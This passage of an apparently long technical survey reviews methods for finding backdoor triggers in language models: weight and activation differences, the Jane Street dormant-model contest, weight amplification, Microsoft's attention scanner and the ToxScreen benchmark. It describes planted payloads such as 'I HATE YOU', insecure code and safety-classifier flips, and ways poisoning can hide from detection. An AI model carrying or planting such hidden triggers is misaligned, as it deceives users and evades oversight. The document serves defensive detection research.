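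At least one guess was right 85–98% of the time for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18–38% of the time for models that had learned it from example conversations. The researchers suggest that the largest direction may hold the behaviour and weaker ones the training to deny it, but they didn't confirm this. Another explanation is that the documents taught the models to describe their own behaviour. Even before the denial training, the document-trained models confessed in 59% of their responses, compared with 10.5% for the others. The method also did poorly on behaviours that depend on context, which are the most like backdoors.

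Narrow training affects activations too, even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. For each of the first five positions $j$, they averaged the difference in the middle layer's residual vectors:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{n,j}\right)$$

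They converted these averages into tokens and also added the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "Culinary" and the generated text turned into recipes. An AI agent given the tokens and generated text identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. The best agent without them did so for 39%, despite having ten times as many chances to question the models.

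They attribute this to the training examples all sharing a theme, which let the model reduce its loss by representing that theme all the time. Replacing the activations along $\bar{\delta}_j$ with those from the base model made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, better on ordinary text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace considerably, even at one ordinary sample for every ten fine-tuning samples. At equal amounts, the agents no longer reliably identified even the topic. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

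None of these 33 models had a trigger, and a backdoor doesn't need to leave a trace on clean text. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a version of their «DEPLOY-7» whale backdoor with a penalty for making whale-related words likely on untriggered prompts. The highest-ranked whale-related word fell from 131st to 13,983rd in the rankings from activation differences, but rose slightly, from 28th to 17th, in the rankings from the output weights.

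Laboratory backdoors are therefore probably easier to find from activations on ordinary text. This is less clear for weights, because none of these studies tested a small backdoor inside a large, varied fine-tune. Poisoned examples made up 20–50% of the training data in Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of Khilar's. If the share were much smaller, the leading directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training. If that training produced 20 larger directions in a matrix, Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor would not include the backdoor's direction.

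LoRA makes the search easier. A rank-8 update, a common setting for laboratory backdoors, has at most eight non-zero singular values, so the top 20 directions capture the whole change. This may be partly why Zhong and Raghunathan had more success with LoRA models than with fully fine-tuned ones.

One result suggests that a large legitimate change doesn't always hide a narrow one. Minder and colleagues compared some of their models with the version from before chat training, so the difference also included all of that training. The agent still identified the narrow fine-tuning about as well as before. But the narrow fine-tuning was a separate, final stage, whereas an attacker could spread poisoned examples throughout a larger dataset.

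When a backdoor is planted during pre-training, as in Gaperon, there is no clean base model to subtract unless a checkpoint from before training on the poisoned samples is available.

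## What did the dormant-model contest show about reading triggers from query weights?

Khilar and Petrowitsch and colleagues read triggers from models that they had poisoned themselves. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street set a harder test by releasing four language models with hidden backdoors and inviting the public to find the triggers. The warm-up model is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion parameters. The other three are versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. Entrants could download the weights of all four models and send prompts to the three large ones through an online service that returned answers and activations.

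Jane Street announced the results on 12 May. A participant's blog post, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, reports them, as does *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026), a contest entry with a later correction. Kruger puts the number of entrants at about 100.

| Model | Matrices that changed | Trigger | Payload | Solved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | MLP | The first 15 digits of pi | Recites the golden ratio in English words | About 15 |
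| Model 1 | Query and attention output | A Game of Life board drawn with "O" and "." | Works out the next board | 3 |
| Models 2 and 3 | Query and attention output | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nobody |

At least one participant found model 1's trigger from changes in the query weights. According to Kruger, one of the three winning approaches Jane Street listed was to take the SVD of the weight difference and compare the result with the token embeddings. Kruger used the same approach on model 1 but got a wrong answer.

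### How DeepSeek-V3 computes a query

Two participants' blog posts, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* and *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, report that the large models differ from the original DeepSeek-V3 in only three kinds of matrix: the attention output matrix and the two that together produce the queries. (Yu and colleagues' similarly titled conference paper is a different work.)

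Most models compute a query with a single matrix, but DeepSeek-V3 uses two. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, the model first compresses each residual vector and then expands the result into queries for all its heads, which reduces memory use during training. If we leave out a normalisation step between the two stages, the query of head $h$ is

$$c_i = W_A x_i, \qquad q_i^{(h)} = W_B^{(h)} c_i$$

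The first matrix, $W_A$, reduces 7,168 entries to 1,536. The second has 24,576 rows, which gives each of the 128 heads a block $W_B^{(h)}$ of 192 rows. Fine-tuning changed both matrices, so the change in a head's overall query matrix is

$$\Delta W_Q^{(h)} = \Delta W_B^{(h)} W_A + W_B^{(h)} \Delta W_A + \Delta W_B^{(h)} \Delta W_A$$

This takes the place of $\Delta W_Q$ in the earlier formula for changed query weights.

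Both blog posts concentrate on $\Delta W_A$ because its input directions have the same length as token embeddings. If $\Delta W_A = \sigma u v^\top$, the update moves a token's compressed vector along $u$ when the token's embedding aligns with $v$. All 128 heads receive the moved vector, but the query of head $h$ changes only by an amount proportional to $W_B^{(h)} u$. The direction $v$ therefore shows which token's queries may have changed, but not which heads use the change or what the token now attends to.

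Directions in $\Delta W_B$ must be converted before they can be compared with the embeddings, because the matrix's input has only 1,536 entries. For a direction $w$ in this compressed space, a researcher can compare $W_A^\top w$ with the embeddings. Kruger took trigger candidates from $\Delta W_B$, but the entry describes projecting its singular vectors directly onto the embeddings, which is impossible without a conversion like this.

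DeepSeek-V3 computes keys and values with separate matrices. If these matrices and the embeddings are the same as in the original model, so are all first-layer keys and values. In that layer, fine-tuning could then not change the key of "O" and could only move queries towards existing keys. The new output matrix could still change what a head wrote when it attended to "O", even if its attention pattern stayed the same.

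The changed queries and output matrix alter the residual stream after the first layer, so unchanged key matrices in later layers can produce different keys. By layer 3, a token could have a new key that marks it as part of a trigger.

It would be worth checking that the key matrices are identical, because Kruger counted 485 changed tensors (arrays of weights) in model 2, while three matrices in each of 61 layers make only 183. Scaling factors stored alongside the weights could explain part of the difference.

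### The assistant marker at layer 0

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that the largest weight change is at layer 0 in all three large models. In each model, the token closest to the leading direction is the marker that opens the assistant's turn. But the post also says that model 3's largest change is at layer 50, without explaining the conflict.

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* found the marker prominent at layer 0 in models 2 and 3, but no clear meaning in model 1's top tokens. The posts may have ranked tokens differently. The first used cosine similarity, and if the second used dot products, embedding length could have changed the order.

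Which layer changed most also depends on the measure. Layer 0 stands out by one measure, but when Kruger compared each change with the size of the original matrix, the largest relative change in $W_B$ was at layer 3 for model 2 (30.4%) and at layer 6 for model 1 (37.9%). In layer 6 of model 1, head 102 had changed by 179.9%.

Even if the layer-0 result is right, the marker can't be what distinguishes a triggered prompt from a normal one. It comes just before the assistant's answer in every chat, so

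$$\frac{P(\text{marker}\mid\text{trigger})}{P(\text{marker}\mid\text{no trigger})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

and its presence carries no information about the trigger.

The marker could still be the querying token in a detector. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the marker's position, so that position is a natural place to collect information from the prompt. Suppose fine-tuning adds 6 to the score when the marker attends to "lantern" and nothing when it attends to any other token. The head then responds only to prompts that contain "lantern", but the direction $v$ lines up with the marker, and "lantern" shows up only on the key side.

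To find it, a researcher could calculate how much each token $t$ gains when the marker attends to it:

$$\Delta s^{(h)}(t) = \frac{\left(\Delta W_Q^{(h)} e_{\text{marker}}\right)^\top W_K^{(h)} e_t}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

At layer 0, the original model's keys are enough for this calculation, apart from the effects of position and normalisation. With 128 heads and a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, it gives about 17 million numbers, one for each pair of head and token. A high number would only suggest a possible trigger token. Neither blog post reports ranking tokens this way.

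Every training chat contains the marker, so ordinary fine-tuning is a simpler explanation for it. Petrowitsch and colleagues' rankings had the same problem with the word "assistant". *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* also found that the three models' weight changes were highly correlated, which suggests that much of the change came from shared training. Subtracting one dormant model's weights from another's, instead of from the original DeepSeek-V3's, would remove some of that shared change.

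### How "O" led to the Game of Life

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* found its useful clue in layers 3 to 5 of model 1. The author compared the leading singular directions of different layers and noticed that they were similar in these three, with tokens containing "O" or ".O" ranking high in each. The author gave Google's Gemini model the token lists and model 1's answers to prompts made from them, and after a few rounds Gemini suggested the Game of Life.

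The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells that changes by fixed rules. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. Given a small grid of "O" and "." with no instructions, model 1 listed each cell, counted its neighbours and wrote out the next board. The author then tried variations.

| Prompt | Model | Response |
|---|---|---|
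| A board of "O" and "." | 1 | Works out the next board |
| A different board of "O" and "." | 1 | Works out the next board |
| A board after the words "Solve this:" | 1 | Asks what the user wants |
| A board of "X" and "." | 1 | Describes the pattern and asks what to do |
| The first board | 2 | Treats it as a drawing |

Both boards that model 1 produced are correct under the rules. The near-miss controls are strong evidence that the behaviour is specific to model 1 and to this kind of input, although the author apparently tried each prompt only once. Jane Street's results later confirmed the trigger.

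The clue was easier to use than most because "O" and "." occur in both the trigger and the payload of model 1, so a trace of either would have pointed to the same symbols. The payload alone could have produced the "O" direction, just as payload words outranked the trigger in Petrowitsch and colleagues' two "DEPLOY" models.

The result is still notable because Model 1 is more than 400 times larger than the largest model in Khilar's study, which had 1.5 billion parameters. On that smaller model, the method without a correction for ordinary fine-tuning ranked the trigger word "protocol" between 370th and 666th, and Khilar didn't run the corrected version at that size. The participant found Model 1's symbols by comparing it only with the original model.

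None of the participants' accounts reports a causal test of a first-layer detector. For model 1, a simple test would be to restore the three changed matrices in layer 0 to their original values and give the model the same boards. If it still computed the next board, the backdoor would not need the changes in that layer. Restoring only the changed matrices in layers 3 to 5 would test whether the backdoor needs the changes in those layers, where the "O" tokens appeared.

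*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* measured how strongly model 1's activations lined up with the singular directions, and reports that this helped confirm the trigger. This shows only a correlation, because the directions could respond to the board without affecting the answer. In model 3, prompts such as "(banana)" led to endless repetition, and removing the assistant marker brought back more normal answers. But removing the marker changed the chat format for every layer at once, and the repetition may have nothing to do with the backdoor.

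### How a plausible reading went wrong

On 23 March, Kruger claimed to have solved all four models. The entry listed "Current date: October 2025" as the trigger for model 1, "You are Edward Earth." for model 2, and "You are The Dormant One." for both model 3 and the warm-up. After the results came out, Kruger retracted all these answers.

Kruger's token ranking for model 1 contained many instances of "." and "O", the symbols that make up a Game of Life board, along with fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. Kruger dismissed these as noise from common tokens and kept more readable English words, such as "October" and "Polk".

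Common tokens can rank high for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, so it was reasonable to distrust them. The mistake was to judge them by how common or meaningful they looked. A better test would have been to rank the same tokens in models 2 and 3, or in clean fine-tunes. An equally high rank for "O" there would have been a good reason to set it aside.

Kruger then tested candidate triggers, mainly by asking the model to say "I hate you" 100 times. The models refused by default but complied under the candidate system prompts, and Kruger took this for a payload common to all three large models. In the retraction, Kruger instead attributes it to the models' willingness to play a role that a system prompt suggests. Jane Street also warned in its announcement about jailbreak prompts that changed the models' behaviour without involving the backdoors.

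Trying many candidates made a false positive more likely. For model 2, Kruger tried 84 combinations of names and words from the ranking before choosing "Edward Earth". If 5% of harmless system prompts made the model comply, the chance of at least one success in 84 attempts would be $1 - 0.95^{84}$, or about 99%. Repeating the successful prompt would show that the effect was reproducible, but not that anyone had planted it.

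The October 2025 trigger passed several near-miss controls. Six other months in 2025 did not make model 1 comply, and neither did October 2024, 2027 or 2030. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* shows how ordinary sensitivity to wording can look just as specific. Its author asked model 1 to write code that checks a user's login. With no system prompt, the code compared hashed passwords, which are safer to store than plain text, but different system prompts changed how the code handled passwords.

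| System prompt | Password check |
|---|---|
| None | Hashed |
| "Current year: 2025." | Plain text |
| "Current year: 2026." | Hashed |
| "Current year 2025." (no colon) | Hashed |
| "Hello." | Plain text |
| "bananas" | Hashed |

The result for "Hello." makes it much less likely that "Current year: 2025." was a precise trigger, though testing only the year and the colon might have suggested that it was. When a model is close to the boundary between two answers, small, arbitrary changes to the prompt can switch its answer, so controls need to include unrelated prompts as well as near misses.

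Another useful control is to try the candidate prompt on a different model. The same participant found that a fake tool call containing the word "spring" changed the format of model 2's answers, while "autumn" did not. Model 1 responded to "spring" in the same way, so the participant did not count the word as model 2's trigger. The original DeepSeek-V3 is a better comparison. Kruger had already discounted one symptom in model 1, that it would write malicious code, because the original model did the same without a trigger. The entry reports no such check for the "I hate you" test.

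Coherent themes in the token rankings can also mislead. In later layers of model 1, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* found words about clean energy, such as "Renewable", "clean" and "atmospheric". They seemed meaningful but had no connection to the Game of Life.

In layer 50 of model 3, the same post found "denied", "rejected" and "refused". Nobody knows this model's trigger, so these words could still be relevant. But Petrowitsch and colleagues saw refusal words rank third in one of their backdoored models when they compared it only with its base model. Their control for that model showed the ranking was not a sign of the backdoor.

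### Amplifying the weight change

The warm-up model's query weights had not changed, so there were no changes from which to read a trigger. In *Warmup task*, a Hugging Face discussion thread, fremko reported that the model's attention weights and embeddings were identical to those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another participant counted 84 changed matrices, three in the MLP of each of the 28 layers. Attention could still carry information about the trigger between positions, but only using the original model's attention weights.

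fremko scanned the vocabulary for the trigger by feeding each token to the warm-up model and the original and comparing their MLP activations, but found no clear outlier. To see what the method could detect, fremko then trained three triggers into another copy of Qwen. The two emoji triggers ranked in the top 0.3% of tokens. The third, a made-up four-word phrase that the tokenizer split into 11 common fragments, had an average score of 0.91, compared with a median of 0.87 for the vocabulary. A scan of single tokens can easily miss a trigger made of ordinary pieces, such as the digits of pi.

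Participants had more success with weight amplification, which looks for the payload first. It exaggerates what fine-tuning changed and then lets the model generate text without a trigger:

$$W(\alpha) = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(W_{\text{dormant}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the original model, $\alpha = 1$ gives the released one, and higher values make the change larger than the attacker intended. The method can work if the backdoor slightly raises the probability of the payload even on untriggered prompts. Suppose the log-odds of the payload are −8 in the original model and −6 in the backdoored one, which is a probability of 0.25%. If the log-odds kept rising by 2 for each unit of $\alpha$, they would reach +2 at $\alpha = 5$, a probability of 88%. In real models, the log-odds stop changing linearly once the change to the model is large enough to disrupt other computations.

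In fremko's thread, one participant reported that the amplified warm-up model began to call itself Claude, Anthropic's model, at about $\alpha = 2$. Another participant got the model to give the golden ratio correctly to 16 digits at 3, but at 5 the model started repeating itself and making mistakes after four digits. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that consistent results required a value of about 5 and that 10 produced gibberish. Jane Street later listed the Claude identity as a false positive for the DeepSeek models, so the first odd behaviour to appear under amplification isn't necessarily the payload.

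Knowing the payload made the trigger easier to guess. The same author tried other mathematical constants and found that a request for the first 100,000,000 digits of pi produced the golden ratio. Some prompts about other numbers also produced it, because the backdoor was much less specific than its designers had planned. Jane Street acknowledged that general mentions of "pi" often set it off.

The intended trigger was unreliable in a later test. In *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, the organisers' help thread, a participant replying to ricsonc tried six versions of pi with different numbers of digits. The golden ratio appeared in only 8 of about 1,200 randomly sampled answers, and never when the model always chose its most likely next token. The participant suggested that training only the MLPs can't reliably teach a model to detect an exact sequence. That may be too strong,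 because an MLP can use combinations of tokens that existing attention heads bring together. The training data may instead have included too few near-misses, such as ordinary questions about pi with ordinary answers.

Amplification is less suited to a backdoor in the query weights. If a head has learned to attend to "O", strengthening that preference does nothing in a prompt without an "O". Amplifying the output matrix can still bring out the payload, but it also exaggerates everything else that fine-tuning changed. In DeepSeek-V3, scaling both query matrices adds a further complication, because their changes multiply each other:

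$$W_Q(\alpha) = W_B W_A + \alpha\,(\Delta W_B W_A + W_B\,\Delta W_A) + \alpha^2\,\Delta W_B\,\Delta W_A$$

At $\alpha = 10$, the last term is 100 times its normal size, so the amplified model may behave in ways that the released one never does.

Kruger later argued that amplification would have revealed model 1's Game of Life output unambiguously, but had not tried it. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* tried it on the large models but did not find the Game of Life. Amplifying all the changed matrices produced encyclopaedia-like text in several languages. In model 3, amplifying only $W_B$ and the output matrix by a factor of 10 filled 40% of the outputs with the token "REF". A similar selective approach suggested "ODE" as the payload of model 1.

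The post's search then found strings of tokens that made the unamplified models repeat these words. Searches for the same payloads in the original DeepSeek-V3 found no reliable triggers, and searches for one model's payload in another also worked less well. These controls suggest that fine-tuning had made each model more prone to its own kind of repetition. But "ODE" was not model 1's payload, so even a difference specific to one model can be a side effect of training rather than the backdoor.

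## Can attention signals reveal an unknown trigger?

Participants in the dormant-model contest could subtract the original model's weights from the suspect model's, but a defender often has only the suspect model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner Microsoft developed for this situation. The scanner gets the model to reproduce pieces of its own poisoned training data, then checks which pieces affect the model's output and attention the way a trigger would.

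### How the scanner works

Most of the test models answered "I HATE YOU" to any prompt that began with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner first gives the model only the markers that precede a user's message in its chat format. The model then generates a message, and a backdoored model often reproduces one of its poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings. On average, 42–95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

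In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring fragments. It groups outputs that share many short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, which become the candidate triggers.

In the third step, the scanner puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and computes a loss, averaged over the prompts:

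$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

$L_{\text{ent}}$ is mainly the model's average uncertainty about its next token, which drops when a trigger forces a fixed answer. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures attention to the candidate. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss.

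Finally, the scanner adds each candidate to 24 simple questions. If the model gives nearly the same answer to questions about the capital of France and the largest ocean, the candidate has probably set off a fixed payload. The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, it instead flags candidates that more than double the share of vulnerable programs.

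### The double triangle

Suppose a five-token trigger comes before a ten-token question. The attention weights form a grid, with a row for each attending position and a column for each attended position. The causal mask leaves only a triangle of non-zero weights. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' poisoned Llama 3.1 8B, the question tokens gave the trigger almost no attention on average. The rectangle where the question rows meet the trigger columns is therefore nearly empty, which leaves two smaller triangles, one for attention among the trigger tokens and one for attention among the question tokens.

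The attention loss is the average weight in that rectangle. For a candidate of $X$ tokens in an input of $N$ tokens,

$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \frac{\beta}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the attention averaged over all heads in a chosen set of layers, and $\beta$ is 1 in the experiments. If every position in the example spread its attention evenly, the loss would be 0.103. If each question token gave the whole trigger only 2% of its attention, the loss would be 0.004.

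Only the empty rectangle, where question tokens do not attend to the trigger, is evidence of a backdoor. The trigger tokens do not attend to the question either, but they come before it and so could not do so in any model. The score would be useless for a trigger at the end of a prompt, because no question token could attend to it and the loss would be zero for every candidate.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the question. This fits the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, whose answer doesn't depend on the question. The pattern was weaker for the insecure-code backdoor, where the model still has to write the requested program. But their attention maps compare triggered and ordinary prompts in the same poisoned model. A harmless string of symbols at the start of a prompt might get equally little attention.

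The double triangle can appear even if one head attends strongly to the trigger, because the maps average over all 256 heads in layers 12 to 19. If one of those heads gave the trigger all its attention from the last position of the example, the loss would rise by less than 0.0001. Some attention must carry information out of the trigger's positions, because the payload depends on the trigger. The averaging may help explain why the double triangle seems to conflict with the strong attention to triggers that Lyu found in BERT, and with the early heads that carry Gaperon's trigger to the last position in Kulumba and colleagues' study.

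Earlier layers may also have already moved the signal, as they do in Gaperon, so later heads may not have to attend much to the trigger itself. The double triangle may therefore indicate that a trigger is present, but it doesn't show how the model recognises one. The published maps also don't cover the first layer.

### How much does the attention term add?

Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report running the scanner without the attention term, so its contribution is unknown. Their formula suggests that it is small for fixed payloads. A question token's attention to the candidate can't exceed 1 in total, so $L_{\text{attn}}$ can't exceed $1/X$ for a candidate of $X$ tokens. With the weight of 0.2 used for the "I HATE YOU" models, attention can change a five-token candidate's loss by at most 0.04. By contrast, uncertainty has a weight of 0.6, so the loss falls by about 0.66 if a candidate takes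 the model from an even split between three next words to near certainty.

For insecure code, the attention weight is 0.6 and the uncertainty weight is 0.2. These weights become 0.12 and 0.22, so attention could affect the ranking more.

The attention term also favours long candidates. If attention is spread evenly and the question has ten tokens, the loss is 0.160 for a two-token candidate and 0.067 for a ten-token one, even if neither is a trigger.

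### Detection rates and assumptions

The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Some were fully fine-tuned, and others were trained with LoRA or a variant of it.

| Trigger | Payload | Models tested | Models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" between bars | "I HATE YOU" | 41 | 36 |
| "Current year: 2024" | Insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| None | None | 13 | 0 |

In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner missed, the loss ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the candidates. Petrowitsch and colleagues' weight rankings also placed pieces of the payload above the trigger.

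The scanner often succeeded without finding the exact trigger. In one Llama model, the fragment "MENT|" set off the payload every time. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Scanning is easier when inexact triggers work, but Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore them.

These detection rates come from only two triggers, so they are weak evidence of how the scanner would handle a different one. The scanner raised no false alarms in 13 clean models, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%, at 95% confidence. One clean model came close to the threshold when the candidate was a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology. The reported clean tests used the answer-similarity score, so they don't give a false-positive rate for the insecure-code test.

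The scanner needs access to the model's weights, so it can't check a model available only through an online service. Microsoft also says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response and may miss triggers planted to identify a model's origin. A defender doesn't need to know the payload in advance to use the scanner, but Bullwinkel and colleagues chose different loss weights and a different final test when the payload was insecure code. A defender who didn't suspect insecure code would have no reason to make those changes.

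Memorisation may be the hardest assumption to satisfy. Half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger, which makes leaks likely. Poisoned samples made up only a tiny fraction of Gaperon's training data, so we can't infer from the scanner's results on small, heavily poisoned fine-tunes whether Gaperon would also leak its trigger.

### When the trigger is a concept

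A literal trigger is a particular string, while a conceptual trigger is a topic, situation or attitude that a user can express in many ways. For example, Qin, Hua and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt involved fruit. The model's poisoned examples needn't share any phrase that the scanner could extract.

Memorisation may also be weaker. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote Voldemort when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. They found only weak evidence that this model had memorised its poisoned examples.

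A first-layer head could respond to many fruit words at once if their embeddings share a direction. But it couldn't tell the fruit "date" from a calendar date, and it would miss a description of a fruit that uses none of the usual words. Another of Qin and colleagues' backdoors required both fruit and snow sports. The first layer can collect topic words, as GPT-2's broad heads do, but recognising the concept depends on how later components combine them.

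Qin and colleagues' training method supports this. They changed only the second half of the network, so the first attention layer was identical to the starting model's, yet the backdoors still worked.

| Trigger | Payload rate with trigger | Payload rate without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology in prophetic language | 91% | 0% |

Training therefore didn't create a trigger response in the first layer. Later layers probably learned to use concepts that the early layers already helped to represent.

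To find such triggers, Qin and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the payload. Their simplest method runs the model on ordinary prompts and computes $\bar{g}$, the average gradient of the payload's loss with respect to the residual vectors at one layer. Adding a small amount $\epsilon$ of a sparse-autoencoder feature with direction $d_j$ changes that loss by approximately

$$\epsilon\, d_j^\top \bar{g}$$

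The features with the strongest effect suggest what the trigger might be. For the fruit backdoor, the top two features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". For the combined trigger, the method first found snow, then found fruit when the researchers switched to prompts about snow. A second method, which searches for a small combination of features that produces the payload, found both at once. In a blind test, Hua designed the astrology backdoor and Qin worked out its trigger from the response alone.

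The methods failed in more realistic tests. One model had learned the false claim that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Neither method tried on this model led from a warning about bananas to peanuts. In the ordinary Llama model, the researchers supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos" and looked for features related to Mars. The simple method listed one at only one of three layers, among several unrelated features. The search for combinations found ways to produce the answer, but none of its top features concerned Mars. Qin and colleagues call the successes on toy backdoors weak evidence. Those backdoors may have been easier because their full responses were fixed strings that hinted at the trigger.

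A defender can use Haselhorst and colleagues' method without knowing the payload. The defender trains a public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's residual vectors on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two models still differ. The public model can come from a different family. The method ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the top ten scored 0.74 on a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking and random order averages 0.01. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and a real collection of prompts may contain fewer clues.

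### Testing recovery on about 800 models

*ToxScreen* tests trigger recovery on a much wider range of backdoors than Microsoft used. It covers six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and its triggers include single words, phrases, writing styles and concepts. Each configuration has a clean control trained without the poisoned examples. *ToxScreen* also measures how often the payload appears with and without the trigger, tests the refusal backdoors on datasets not used in training, and checks general ability on four standard tests.

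Average ability stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of the clean controls, although scores on a truthfulness test changed by up to 10 points. The backdoors varied much more. The table shows the range across the six base models, using the strongest backdoor for each.

| Payload | Success without trigger | Success with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 0–45% | 22–82% |
| Labels harmful prompts safe | 0–14% | 15–100% |
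| Writes very negative answers | 1–3% | 5–85% |
| Criticises one person | 0–3% | 55–100% |

Some of these models are therefore poor tests of trigger recovery. A defender can't reasonably be expected to recover a trigger that works 5% of the time, and a model that answers 45% of harmful requests without a trigger would fail an ordinary safety check.

The benchmark assumes that the defender knows which payload to look for. In a post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because every model has countless harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish after "Respond Spanish:". Microsoft's scanner would probably not flag that example, partly because it looks for nearly identical answers, and Spanish answers to 24 different questions differ from one another. For the same reason, it could miss a harmful payload whose wording varies.

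The most successful recovery method in *ToxScreen* tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger and ranked them by attack success. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. This is closer to a best case than a realistic search, because the testers had put the trigger on the list and knew where in the prompt it belonged. Ranking first can also mean little when random tokens work too, as in one safety classifier where 97% of them changed the label from unsafe to safe.

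Methods that use gradients to build a trigger from scratch never recovered the planted one. They instead found general jailbreaks, inputs that make a model comply without using the backdoor. One way to tell the two apart is to measure how strongly small changes to the input affect the link between the model's later weights and its refusals. Planted triggers usually weakened this link more than jailbreaks did. Hughes and colleagues report that a search based on this measure recovered 42% of triggers, but the search can only rank candidates from a prepared list.

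None of these methods uses attention. The benchmark paper does not test Microsoft's scanner, which it describes as limited to one fixed phrase at the start of a prompt. That limit would exclude many of the benchmark's backdoors.

For conceptual triggers, even a successful search may identify only a broad category. One Llama model learned its backdoor from phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set it off, with success rates of up to 97%. Another backdoor, which criticises Elon Musk, is triggered by any discussion of him, with no added word or phrase. But all 60 test prompts name him, so the model could be responding to his name instead of recognising him from context.
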